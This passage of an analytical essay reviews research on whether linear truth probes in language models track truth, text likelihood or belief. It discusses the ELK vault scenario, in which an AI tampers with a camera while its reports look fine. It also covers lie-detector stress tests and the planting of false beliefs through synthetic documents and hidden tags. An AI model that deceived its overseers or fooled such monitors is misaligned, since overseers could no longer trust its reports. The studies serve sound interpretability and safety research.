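A statement can also be unlikely because the things it names don't exist. For *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) wrote statements with invented names, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", alongside true and false statements about cities, medicines and the meanings of words. An ordinary probe can only classify the invented statements as true or false, and it often does so with high confidence. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad instead trained three linear classifiers, for "true", "false" and "neither", and combined their outputs into three probabilities. Their method also searches all of a statement's tokens for the signal, while most probes use only the last one.

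In tests on 16 models, the signal for "neither" was distinct from the signals for truth and falsehood, which were not mirror images of each other. Common probes also didn't give a direction that transferred reliably, which conflicts with the more optimistic results above.

The third signal, which appears for the statement about Staakess, counts against the view that models track only how likely a statement is. Hardly any text could be less likely, so on that view the statement should look like an extreme falsehood. However, the signal may only show that the model responds differently to strange names. It also complicates the view that models represent only whether a statement is true, because the statement about Staakess is no more true than "Paris is in Australia" and the two should then look alike. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad interpret the third signal as a lack of support, in what the model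 has learned, for both the statement and its negation. The signal would then reflect the model's information rather than a fact about Staakess.

### Unfamiliar wording and harder questions

The best recent evidence for the continuation reading is in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025). They changed how statements were presented, making them less and less like the training text while keeping the facts the same. As the wording became less familiar, true and false statements became harder to separate, with every model, probing method and dataset they used. They conclude that the models rely on brittle surface features.

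True and false statements may also separate less clearly when the wording is odd because the model fails to work out what a garbled sentence says. That failure wouldn't mean that the direction tracks familiarity. The two explanations predict different errors. If the direction partly tracks familiarity, odd wording should push true statements toward the false side and leave false ones where they are. If the model can't understand the sentences, both true and false statements should drift toward the middle. Weaker separation alone is compatible with either explanation. Haller and colleagues also found that how often a topic appears in the training text did not explain how robust the separation was for that topic, which is a little surprising if familiarity is all that matters.

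Poulis and colleagues kept the wording simple and made the statements harder to check. A probe fitted to plain city statements also worked on negated ones and on pairs joined by "and". It did much worse on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund". The model had some information about whether these were true, because a probe fitted to them directly scored 0.82. But a probe fitted to the same kind of statement about two cities scored only 0.57 on the longer lists. Similarly, probes fitted to sums with two operations scored below 0.65 on sums with three.

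This is a problem for the idea that one direction represents truth in general, but less clearly for the view that a direction represents truth about simple facts. Length or model size may explain part of the drop, since the harder statements are also longer and the largest model in the study has 9 billion parameters. One of the study's results even favours a broader view. At layer 25, a probe fitted only to equations such as "37 + 15 = 52" averaged 0.96 on three kinds of city statement, one of them negated. Since no score can exceed 1, it must have scored at least 0.88 on the negated statements, for which truth and likelihood conflict.

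Asking the model to judge a statement also changed the direction. Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual statement and "Answer:" after it. In the early and middle layers, the direction they found was almost perpendicular to the one for the statement alone. Such prompts are a risky way to look for a representation of truth, because the model is about to reply after "Answer:", and its internal state may represent the coming "yes" or "no". Replacing the colon with a full stop made little difference, but this doesn't rule out the problem, because the question still calls for a reply.

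Bao and colleagues tested whether probes transfer in the other direction, from bare statements to questions and answers. They report that the probes transferred well, and that using them to filter out doubtful answers left a better set. Poulis and colleagues describe this transfer as weaker than the transfer to logical combinations of statements.

### What stays the same when the wording changes

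On Schulte's constancy proposal, a state represents what stays the same while the stimulation varies. In the middle layers of a capable model, "Paris is in France", its German translation and "Paris is not in Australia" all fall on the true side, though they differ greatly in how likely anyone is to write them. A state that represented a statement's probability would vary with the wording. The experiments with gibberish and odd wording show that the constancy is imperfect, but it is good enough to make the simplest continuation reading implausible for these models and statements. It also meets Balthazar's restriction at least in part, because the training text expressed the same facts in many ways.

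However, writers' beliefs also stay the same under these changes, since a German who believes that Paris is in France will say so in German. Herrmann and Levinstein even require a fair degree of logical consistency before calling a state a belief. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they can't separate truth from what is widely believed, and this limitation therefore applies equally to the later work with other languages and connectives.

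Schulte's rule of choosing the nearest natural cause may favour the belief reading, because writers' beliefs are a closer cause of the text than the facts are. Writers disagree, so "what writers believe" may not be a natural enough cause, but the rule doesn't support the truth reading over the belief reading.

The second version of the continuation reading also fits the evidence if the state represents what a reliable document would go on to say. Suppose that accurate text follows the true statements "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in Australia" 90% of the time, and the false statements "Paris is in Australia" and "Paris is not in France" 40% of the time. "Paris is in France" may be thousands of times more common than "Paris is not in Australia", but a model should make the same prediction about the accuracy of the text that follows. A state that tracked this prediction would still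 separate true statements from false ones when they were negated or translated. It could also classify the estate agent's lie as false, because someone who has just lied about termites is unreliable about the roof too.

Distinguishing these readings requires statements that reliable writers get wrong. More negations and translations won't distinguish them, because the fact, the writers' belief and what a reliable document would say next still agree when a statement is reworded.

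## Questions where the human answer is wrong

People supply the labels for truth probes, so a probe could learn to predict what a person would say, even when that person is wrong. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) described this danger in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, using an imaginary security system as an example.

### The guarded vault

In their example, an AI system protects a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part of the system, the predictor, predicts what the camera will show after any given sequence of actions. The system then looks for a sequence whose predicted video people would approve of. Some sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one of them might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera while the video still looks fine. But the predictor's calculations would still have to account for the tampering somewhere, because otherwise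 it couldn't predict what the camera would show.

The developers therefore want to train a *reporter*, which takes the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They can train it only on scenes where people are sure of the answer. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training might produce. The *direct translator* extracts the diamond's location from the predictor's state and reports it in human terms. If the predictor keeps a record of what is at each point in space, the translator searches that record and reports whether the diamond is in the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country. The *human simulator* extracts only the video and the actions from the predictor's state, and infers what a person who saw them would conclude.

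If people label 1,000 training scenes correctly and each reporter gives the correct answer a probability of 0.99, both reporters have an average loss of about 0.01, so the loss does not favor either one. If people instead mislabel 10 of the scenes, the translator gives those 10 labels a probability of only 0.01, and its average loss rises to about 0.056. The simulator's loss stays at about 0.01 because it predicts the mistaken labels too.

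This training problem resembles the frog's indeterminacy, except that in Fodor's example "fly" and "small dark moving thing" described the same detector. The translator and the simulator are different mechanisms that give the same answers in training, but they would give different answers the first time something fooled the camera. Which one the developers get therefore depends on something other than those training answers, such as which is easier to learn.

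The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a proposal to favour reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's state, since a reporter that simulates a person ignores most of that state. A reporter could get around this by using the state as a source of random numbers. It would use them to pick one of the situations that a person would think possible after seeing the video, and answer as if it were real. Its answers would then vary a great deal without depending on where the diamond was.

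A truth probe is a very simple reporter, and it too may read a state that tracks human judgement instead of truth. The text case is also harder than the vault in one respect, because the camera responds to what happens in the room whatever anyone believes, while most facts reach a language model only through people who wrote about them.

### Searching without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to avoid human judgement by fitting a probe without labels. Their method, *contrast-consistent search*, turns each question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It subtracts the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each of them, and does the same for the "No" texts, so that the last word alone no longer separates the two groups. It then looks for a probe that gives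 the two texts probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$ with the smallest possible loss:

$$L = \left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2.$$

The first term is zero if the two probabilities add up to one. The second is small if at least one of them is close to zero, which stops the probe from giving everything a probability of 0.5.

For the question "Are bats blind?", suppose a probe gives "Yes" a probability of 0.3 and "No" 0.8. The first term is $(0.3 - 0.2)^2 = 0.01$ and the second is $0.3^2 = 0.09$, for a loss of 0.10. A probe that gave both answers 0.5 would have a loss of 0.25. But a probe that gave "Yes" 0.8 and "No" 0.3 would also have a loss of 0.10, so the loss does not distinguish the misconception from the correct answer.

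If a probe swaps the answers to every question, its loss stays the same, and it has found the right direction with the wrong sign. In their tests, Burns and colleagues chose whichever sign gave the higher accuracy. A probe could also swap only the answers to questions that most people get wrong, and this wouldn't change its loss either. Burns and colleagues hoped that few other features in a model are consistent in the way truth is, so that a search for consistency would usually find truth.

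On average over five models and ten datasets, Burns and colleagues' method answered 71.2% of questions correctly. The models' own answers, adjusted so that they chose each option equally often, were right 67.2% of the time, and a probe fitted with labels was right 83.7% of the time. Burns and colleagues also put a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one. This reduced the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the method's accuracy went from 82.1% to 83.8%. But the wrong answers may not have caused UnifiedQA's drop, because correctly answered questions had a similar effect.

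### Alice's opinion

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss can't single out truth. Let $h$ be any property that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. For a probe with $p^+ = h$ and $p^- = 1 - h$, the first term of the loss is $[h - (1 - (1 - h))]^2 = 0$. The second term is also zero, because either $h$ or $1 - h$ is always zero. So every such property, including "most people would answer yes", has a probe with zero loss.

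The theorem shows that these probes exist, but not that a linear probe can express them or that a search would find them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested the method on film reviews, which the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla had to classify as positive or negative. They added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the end of the rest. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, the level expected from guessing, and many of the probes sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word.

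They then replaced the random words with the opinion of a character called Alice. The prompt described her as an expert and stated what she thought of each review. The probes predicted Alice's opinion accurately but failed to predict whether the review was positive. The method seems to have found a representation of what someone believes, but Farquhar and colleagues point out that it may have found something simpler, which is whether the word for Alice's opinion matches the word at the end of the prompt. Their data fit both interpretations, so this is another case of the disjunction problem.

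In another of their experiments, Alice sorted texts by topic, and the prompt explained that she always gave wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism. The last text came without any statement of her opinion, so there was no word to match. When that text was about a company, almost half of the probes, which differed only in their random starting values, gave Alice's answer. Two other label-free methods mostly gave the right topic. But a model seems able to represent a character's view in a form that this method can pick out instead of the truth.

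Burns suggested in a separate essay that truth-like features might be few enough to check one by one. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this, because a model that predicts internet text would benefit from representing the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people. Their reply is persuasive, since each set of beliefs is roughly consistent with itself and helps to predict what some writers will say next.

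Later work has not resolved the problems with the original argument. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) repeats that any yes-or-no property should be consistent under negation, and reports that the search doesn't reliably find good solutions on every dataset. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tried to fix the method for cases where some other feature is more prominent than knowledge. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adds that the method needs questions with clear positive and negative cases, so it still relies on some human judgement.

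*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) introduced a newer label-free method, which looks for labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. The method can only find a concept that the model already connects with the task. In one of the paper's tests, the researchers defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, and the method did no better than guessing. For questions of fact, the concept it finds might be truth or what people accept as true.

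Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested a range of methods on data with several prominent features. One dataset contained statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, labelled for accuracy and political leaning. Most methods sorted the statements by political leaning even when the prompt asked about accuracy. The methods included the strategy that the vault's developers would try, fitting a probe with labels on an easier task, in this case comparing numbers. No method was reliable on all the tests. Canavan and colleagues list human beliefs among the features that may be more prominent than truth, but they tested others, such as politics, punctuation and a character's agreement.

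### Models that go wrong when Bob appears

Researchers can check whether a probe follows the truth or the model's answers by testing it on a model trained to make mistakes. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained 96 models, each on one of 12 sets of questions. The models learned to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make a particular kind of error when "Bob" appeared. For example, when a prompt with "Bob" asked whether a city is in the northern hemisphere, they learned to say yes if the city is east of Greenwich and no if it is west, which gives the wrong answer for both Sydney and Chicago.

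Mallen and colleagues fitted probes only to Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. In Alice's prompts, the correct answer is also the answer that the model is about to give, so a probe could learn to track either. They measured how much of the truth a probe recovered by

$$R = \frac{A - A_{\text{floor}}}{A_{\text{ceiling}} - A_{\text{floor}}},$$

where each $A$ is a score on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The floor is the score of a probe that had learned Bob's answers, and the ceiling is that of a probe fitted and tested on Alice's prompts.

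On questions where Alice and Bob disagree, the best method recovered 89% of the gap. When fitted only to Alice's easier questions, it scored 0.79 on Bob's harder ones, recovering about three quarters of the gap between the floor of 0.53 and the ceiling of 0.87. Mallen and colleagues fitted contrast-consistent search to the same easy questions, and it recovered 54%. It recovered only 15% when they let it use all the unlabelled questions, as its inventors intended.

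These results count against the view that the direction represents the answer that will come next, at least in the middle layers. In later layers, some probes followed the model's output. The results also count against the view that the direction represents the beliefs of the writer who appears in the text, since the probes mostly disagreed with Bob. But informed people would give Alice's answers, and hardly anyone shares Bob's errors, so the experiment can't separate truth from what people generally believe. The models were also trained on Alice's correct answers, so it isn't clear how much of the result comes from text prediction alone.

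*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) tested whether probes track the correct answer or the model's output, using a game in which the model's role determines whether it should answer truthfully or deceptively. Probes fitted only to truthful play read the true answer in the middle layers but reversed it in later ones. This reversal can occur even if the model still represents the truth, because a probe can mix a direction for truth with one for the answer that the role requires. Probes fitted only to plain statements similarly mix the two directions described by Bürger and colleagues. The paper recommends fitting probes to both truthful and deceptive play where labelled examples exist.

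In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give hints about a secret word without stating it, then recovered the word from the model's internals. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona within the model to reveal the model's hidden knowledge. Such work, like the experiments with Bob, contrasts the truth with the model's output, and people have no mistaken opinion that a probe could detect instead.

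When a model answers wrongly, the right answer may still be recoverable from its output scores, without probing its activations. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes a model that was asked whether conclusions followed from their premises and answered "yes" every time. Half the conclusions didn't follow, so its accuracy was 50%. But the gap between its output scores for "yes" and "no" was usually larger for the valid conclusions, and ranking the conclusions by this gap separated valid from invalid with a score of 0.887.

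### Popular misconceptions

TruthfulQA, a collection of 817 questions that Lin and colleagues published in 2021, comes closer to separating truth from common belief. They chose questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a misconception. One asks what shape scholars used to think the Earth was. The popular answer is flat, but the correct answer is round.

In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) fitted probes to the outputs of *attention heads*, the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. They used 5,918 pairs, each made of one of these questions and a true or false answer. The best probe on the model LLaMA-7B classified 83.3% of held-back pairs correctly. Calling every answer false would score about 56%, because more of the answers are false than true. Li and colleagues found that the probe was about 40 percentage points more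 accurate than the answers the model generated.

They then tried to close the gap by changing the activations while the model wrote. For each of the 48 heads whose probes did best, they replaced the output $x$ with

$$x' = x + \alpha\sigma\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the truth direction for that head, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the activations along it, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. With this change, the proportion of answers that were both true and informative rose from 32.5% to 65.1% in Alpaca, according to automatic judges.

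The effect of the push depended on its direction. Without a push, 30.5% of LLaMA-7B's answers were true and informative, and a push in a random direction raised this only to 31.2%. The direction found by contrast-consistent search raised it to 33.4%, and the one found by subtracting averages, as Marks and Tegmark do, raised it to 42.3%. However, the push had much less effect on how the models ranked ready-made answers. Alpaca gave a true answer the highest probability on 27.8% of the questions before the push and on 31.9% after it. Part of the improvement may therefore come from more cautious answers rather than better access to the facts.

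These results may not rule out the view that the direction represents common belief, even though the wrong answers are the popular ones. When a probe is fitted to TruthfulQA, its sign is fitted on the same questions. If the model has a direction for how popular a claim is, the probe can treat unpopularity as a sign of truth and score well without detecting truth.

A better test is to find a direction using questions about common misconceptions, then apply it to ordinary questions, where the true answer is usually also the popular one. If the direction represented only unpopularity, it should make a model's answers worse there. Li and colleagues instead found that their directions, applied unchanged to three other question sets, raised LLaMA-7B's accuracy from 46.6% to 51.3% on real search queries, from 89.6% to 91.1% on trivia and from 35.7% to 40.2% on an exam-style test. The gains are small,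 but they suggest that the directions don't just represent unpopularity.

Newer evidence is harder to reconcile with the idea of a single direction. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) fitted probes to TruthfulQA in 11 models. The probes scored 0.80 to 0.97 on unseen questions, far above methods that rely on the model's outputs. They had no such advantage on standard questions. Probes fitted to one collection and tested on another scored only 0.39 to 0.66. A direction that represented truth in general should have done much better.

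The style of the answers may explain some of this. Correct answers to questions about myths often have a debunking tone, which would help a probe on TruthfulQA but not on ordinary questions. The smallest model that Cho and colleagues tested, a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, scored 0.80, although it has probably not learned most of the answers. They ruled out answer length and several other surface features as explanations, but tone is harder to measure.

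Fitting a probe to several collections at once raised the scores to between 0.73 and 0.91 in instruction-trained models with at least a billion parameters. This is better evidence for truth, since popularity points the wrong way in one of the collections. It still isn't conclusive, because a probe can add features together. Suppose that the model records popularity as 1 for popular claims and −1 for unpopular ones, and debunking tone as 1 where it is present and 0 elsewhere. A probe that adds popularity to three times the tone gives these scores:

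| Claim | Popularity | Tone | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary truth | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Ordinary falsehood | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Correction of a myth | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| Popular myth | 1 | 0 | 1 |

This probe ranks every true claim above every false one within each collection, although neither of the features it uses is truth. Researchers would see it fail if they ranked the collections together, because myths and ordinary truths have the same score, or if they tested it on corrections of myths written in a neutral tone.

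Farquhar and colleagues also tried label-free methods on TruthfulQA, with Chinchilla. Accuracy was poor with a plain prompt. It improved when the prompt asked for literal answers that avoid common myths, whether or not the prompt also had a fictional professor give them. If the methods had found truth, these instructions shouldn't have affected accuracy, unless they helped the model understand the questions. We would expect this improvement if the model represents several points of view and the prompt makes a careful one more prominent.

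### What experts believe

Together, the tests on misconceptions make it unlikely that the direction represents what most people believe, at least when researchers find it with labels from both myths and ordinary facts. They are much weaker evidence that it represents truth rather than what reliable writers believe. Each question in TruthfulQA has a reference answer that a trusted online source supports, so someone had already written down the correct answer, quite possibly in a text that the models learned from.

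Informed people reject the myths in TruthfulQA, just as they reject the misconception about the tongue in the version where the textbooks are right. A direction that tracked careful writers' beliefs would therefore put these myths on the false side, as would a direction that tracked truth.

Opinions that experts have given up don't help much either. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) found that models can play historical characters with little change in their truth scores, but today's experts also reject those characters' errors, so the result doesn't separate truth from current expert opinion. Arithmetic looks more promising, but it doesn't rule out the belief reading. Most long sums have never been written down, so a probe that classifies one correctly can't be tracking an opinion anyone holds. However, the belief reading also covers what people would assert, and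 anyone who worked out the sum would assert the right answer.

The best cases would be questions that experts get wrong even after careful thought. Suppose researchers collect 200 experiments whose results came out after a model's training text ends, and most specialists had predicted the wrong result in 60 of them. They then fit a probe to everyday facts and apply it unchanged to statements of the real results. If the direction tracks expert opinion, those 60 results should fall mostly on the false side. If it tracks truth, and the model has relevant information that the specialists missed, more of them should fall on the true side. A model without such information would fail the test whether the direction tracks truth or opinion, so only a success would be informative. The test also has to use models trained on older text, because newer models' training text will include the specialists'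 corrections.

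## Models taught or told to hold false beliefs

It is hard to find many questions that experts get wrong, but researchers can create a similar conflict by instructing or training a model to assert something false. They then check whether the false statement's score on the truth direction moves toward the true side. If the direction followed the beliefs of whatever character the model is playing, the score should rise as soon as the model takes on the role.

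### Playing Darwin

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black tested this with ten historical people, such as Charles Darwin and Ada Lovelace, and five historical types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each of these 15 characters, a language model wrote 120 *era-believed* statements, which are false but which the character would probably have accepted. One of Darwin's is "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves." It also wrote 120 *era-false* statements on similar topics, which are also false but which the character would have rejected. Since all the statements are false, truth alone can't explain a difference between the two groups' scores.

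The researchers changed Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct in five ways:

- a system prompt (standing instructions placed before a conversation) that described the character
- up to 32 questions and answers about the character's life, which did not name the character
- *fine-tuning*, a short further round of training, on 300 answers written in character
- Open Character Training, a longer procedure that also trains the model on its own self-descriptions as the character
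- fine-tuning on bad medical advice, which doesn't create a historical character but makes the model misbehave on unrelated subjects too, an effect called *emergent misalignment*

They scored the statements with probes fitted to Marks and Tegmark's simple statements, and rescaled the scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1. They fitted a new probe whenever training had changed the model's parameters.

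After fine-tuning on a character's answers, the model identified itself as the character 98% of the time. But the average score of false statements believed in the character's era rose by only 0.05, to 0.43, while true statements that the character would also have accepted averaged 0.86. Sturgeon and colleagues then made the model begin with one of the false claims and had a user reply that many experts disagree. The model stood by the claim 14% of the time, compared with 65% for the true statements. They conclude that role-play changes a model's output far more than what it represents as true.

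The role had some effect on the probe's raw scores. Scores fell less for era-believed statements than for era-false ones, by 0.86 with the system prompt and 0.93 after fine-tuning. Those differences aren't obviously small, but with a refitted probe on the 0-to-1 scale, the difference after fine-tuning was −0.03, so it is hard to know how much weight to give the raw-score differences.

### Whether past belief raises a score

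If era-believed statements rose by 0.05 to reach 0.43, they scored about 0.38 before any training. That seems well above the average of 0 for ordinary falsehoods. It would support the belief reading, because people once wrote these claims sincerely and some of their books are probably in the training text. A direction that reflected the beliefs of all writers, past and present, might then give the claims intermediate scores.

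The scale doesn't support this inference, because its zero comes from different falsehoods, such as a city placed in the wrong country. The fair comparison is with era-false statements, which cover the same topics as the era-believed ones. In the raw scores that Sturgeon and colleagues report, era-believed statements average −1.10, era-false ones −0.97 and the true ones 0.41. If we set era-false statements to 0 and the true ones to 1, era-believed statements come out at

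$$\frac{-1.10 - (-0.97)}{0.41 - (-0.97)} \approx -0.09.$$

In a plot of every layer, the two kinds of falsehood also score nearly the same before the model takes on a role. Past belief therefore doesn't seem to raise a statement's score. The 0.38 probably reflects the subject matter or wording, since a claim about the aether is harder to assess than one about the location of Paris.

This is weak evidence against the view that the truth direction represents the beliefs of writers from every period, not just those of informed writers today. The evidence is weak because most modern texts that mention the aether explain that it doesn't exist.

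The researchers also fitted a probe to separate era-believed statements from era-false ones, and it was right 95.2% of the time. Its direction was almost perpendicular to the truth direction, with a cosine of −0.003. The model therefore has information about what an era accepted, and this lies along a separate direction. The angle is less independent evidence than it seems, because the truth probe gives the two groups nearly the same average score, so a direction that separates them could hardly lie close to the truth direction. The new probe may also depend on vocabulary, because words such as "phlogiston" are a good clue to a discarded theory.

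Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their truth probes may track coherence or likelihood, and that claims believed in a particular era are more plausible than the simple falsehoods used to fit the probes. They also fitted the original probe to bare statements and applied it to statements in a chat. In Llama, this worked well at layer 56, with a score of 0.92, but was no better than guessing at layers 24 to 30. Some of their results come from layer 30, including a weak correlation between a statement's probe score and whether the model defends the statement.

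### Changes that go beyond a role

Open Character Training had a larger effect. At layer 56, era-believed statements gained 0.20 relative to era-false ones, and the model stood by them 62% of the time. Truths the character would have rejected also lost 0.15 relative to those it would have accepted. The direction of the change is fairly clear but its size is not, because the gain for era-believed statements was only 0.04 with the original model's probe, but 0.39 when the researchers kept that probe's direction and recalculated the 0 and 1 points on the trained model.

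After training on bad medical advice, scores rose by 0.28 on average for false statements that denied historical atrocities or praised the people responsible, but by only 0.01 for false statements about ordinary facts. Medical advice is not evidence about twentieth-century history, so a defender of the truth reading has to treat the rise as a side effect of training. The belief reading explains it more directly. The persona account of truthfulness implies that the training would make a disreputable kind of writer more prominent, which would raise the scores of claims that such writers make.

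That explanation doesn't fit every result. When the researchers trained another model, Qwen 2.5 14B, on insecure code, scores for denials of atrocities rose by 0.23, but scores for false statements in favour of AI systems dominating people fell by 0.36. We would expect the same disreputable writer to endorse both. The models trained on medical advice also defended false claims on every subject, including ones whose scores had hardly moved, so this isn't good evidence that the direction had changed.

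### Probes that follow instructions

In the historical study, the researchers supplied the statements, which the model might never have produced itself. For *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 answers that three models wrote themselves. The models answered each question once as an ordinary assistant and once as one of 15 characters who reject established facts, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician or a wizard from the Harry Potter books.

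The researchers first tested whether probes ranked the true answers above the false ones when each answer followed the prompt that had produced it. A probe could pass this test by recognising the prompts, so they then placed both answers after the character's prompt. They also built three tests in which the truth conflicts with something that often accompanies it:

- *Likelihood.* The model has been playing a game that rewards wrong answers, so the wrong answer is now much more probable.
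- *A character's belief.* The prompt describes Nora, who privately thinks that 7 times 6 is 13 but may or may not give that answer.
- *Compliance.* The prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", breaks the rule and the false one, "[11]", follows it.

The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means the probe ranked every false answer above every true one.

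| Texts used to fit the probe | Own prompts | Character's prompt | Likelihood | Character's belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain and negated statements | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.07 |
| The same statements in a chat | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| Chat statements plus demands for wrong answers | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

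The likelihood column is further evidence against the simple continuation reading, because probes fitted to factual statements rated the true answer higher even when it was very improbable. The compliance column is a problem for all three readings, because a score of 0.07 means the probe rated the wrong answer in the requested brackets higher in 93% of comparisons. This is the disjunction problem again, since the direction could represent "true or as instructed". A direction that represented whether an answer is the right one to give would behave this way, because in ordinary conversations the right answer is usually both true and in the requested form.

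The last row suggests that the usual direction mixes two features. Von Klinski and colleagues added training questions for which the prompt required a wrong answer, and labelled each answer by whether it was true. The resulting probe passed every test. A similar remedy in *The Truth Was Never Gone* recovered the true answer perfectly, even in the final layer.

These data cannot distinguish truth from informed opinion. The researchers kept only questions that the ordinary assistant answered correctly every time, and they define a lie as a statement that contradicts this *default belief*. Each true answer is therefore also the assistant's usual answer and the one informed people would give. The last probe shows only that the model still represents that answer while it plays a character.

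The last probe did worst on fictional characters, scoring 0.89 for the Harry Potter wizard when both answers followed his prompt. One of his questions is whether a winged horse is a living animal. In his world it is, so in some of the probe's errors the model's state may reflect what is true in the story. Other confusions probably remain. In Google's Gemma 4, the probe based on "Did you lie?" was nearly perfect on all three special tests but scored 0.17 with the character's prompt.

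### Facts planted by false documents

A prompt about Darwin gives the model a role but no reason to think that light needs an aether. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, supplied something more like evidence. For each of 24 false claims, they had a language model write 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbooks, that presented the claim as true. One claim was that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F. They then trained Llama 3.3 70B to predict these documents, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

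The trained models used the claims in tasks that didn't mention them, such as estimating a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. They mostly kept to the claims when they debated another model, and when they were warned that they had just learned something false and should answer from common sense. Claims that contradict basic science were easier to dislodge. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

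The researchers fitted a truth probe to ordinary multiple-choice answers and applied it to the planted claims. The probe usually classed a planted claim as true and the fact it had replaced as false, except when the claim was among the most absurd. Slocum and colleagues, summarizing the work, suggest that these errors show the model genuinely believes the claim. If the probe had still detected the falsehood, they write, that would suggest the model "knows" better.

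In a stricter test, they planted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in a smaller model, then searched for any direction that would separate false from true on a subject left out of the fitting. They found one that worked for most of the planted falsehoods, but it failed on all the invented events dated after the model's training text ends and on three of the five dated before. Even where it worked, the model may not have disbelieved the claims. The direction responded partly to how normal a text seemed, and the invented documents contain more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do.

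With persuasive system prompts, the ordinary probe also classified many of the false claims as true, although the models often gave up those claims under pressure. Prompts changed little in the historical study, perhaps because its character prompts only described a person, while Slocum and colleagues used the most convincing of 20 prompts for each claim. A state that represents truth should respond more to an argument for a claim than to a description of someone who accepts it. The compliance test suggests an explanation less favorable to the view that the probe tracks truth, which is that a prompt asserting a claim also makes agreement the expected answer.

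Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, looked for signs of disbelief without using a truth direction. They translated activations from the middle layers of Qwen3-8B into the words those activations make more likely, and counted words such as "false" and "wrong". After training on documents about one false claim, the model no longer produced this signal for that claim but still produced it for other false claims, so the training had not simply weakened its response to falsehoods in general.

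They then trained a single model on documents about some 10,000 false claims, each document preceded by its claim in a special tag. When they put a new false claim in the tag, the model acted on it without mentioning the tag in 86% of answers to simple questions, compared with 9% before training. The signal of falsehood nearly disappeared for these claims too, but the model gave them up more readily when challenged than models trained on a single claim did.

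This second experiment fits the continuation reading better than the truth reading. The tag usually contained a false claim during training, but it always indicated what the next document would assert. Training therefore favored learning that the following text would agree with the tag over learning that the tag was true. However, the signal depends on which words the model is likely to produce, and it may not behave like a truth direction.

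### Misled by the evidence

False documents can move a statement to the true side, but this doesn't show that the direction tracks text instead of truth, because a state that represents truth should go wrong when the evidence is misleading. Someone who read thousands of articles about baking cakes at 450°F would probably come to believe them, and that false belief would still be about cakes, not about the articles.

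Suppose the initial odds that a claim is true are 1 to 999, and each document is twice as likely to exist if the claim is true. Ten independent documents multiply the odds by $2^{10} = 1{,}024$, which makes them roughly even. A claim that starts at one in a trillion needs about 40 documents to reach even odds. Documents that copy one another are weaker evidence, but a system that estimated truth well would not ignore thousands of them. Slocum and colleagues found that planting a false answer worked better when the original model assigned it a higher probability. The continuation reading predicts this too, because an absurd claim conflicts with more of the text that the model has already learned.

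One of their results fits less well with the idea that the model weighs evidence. When they rewrote the documents to mention famous people and institutions, invented ones or none, the model's answers didn't clearly change. A good judge of evidence would give more weight to a well-known authority, but so would a system that tracked the beliefs of reliable writers, so the result doesn't favour the belief reading either.

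The moved score is a mistake on the truth reading, because cakes don't bake best at 450°F. It is also a mistake on the belief reading if the relevant group is real people, since a language model wrote the documents and bakers don't believe them. The score may be correct on the continuation reading, because the model's latest training text contains the 450°F claim.

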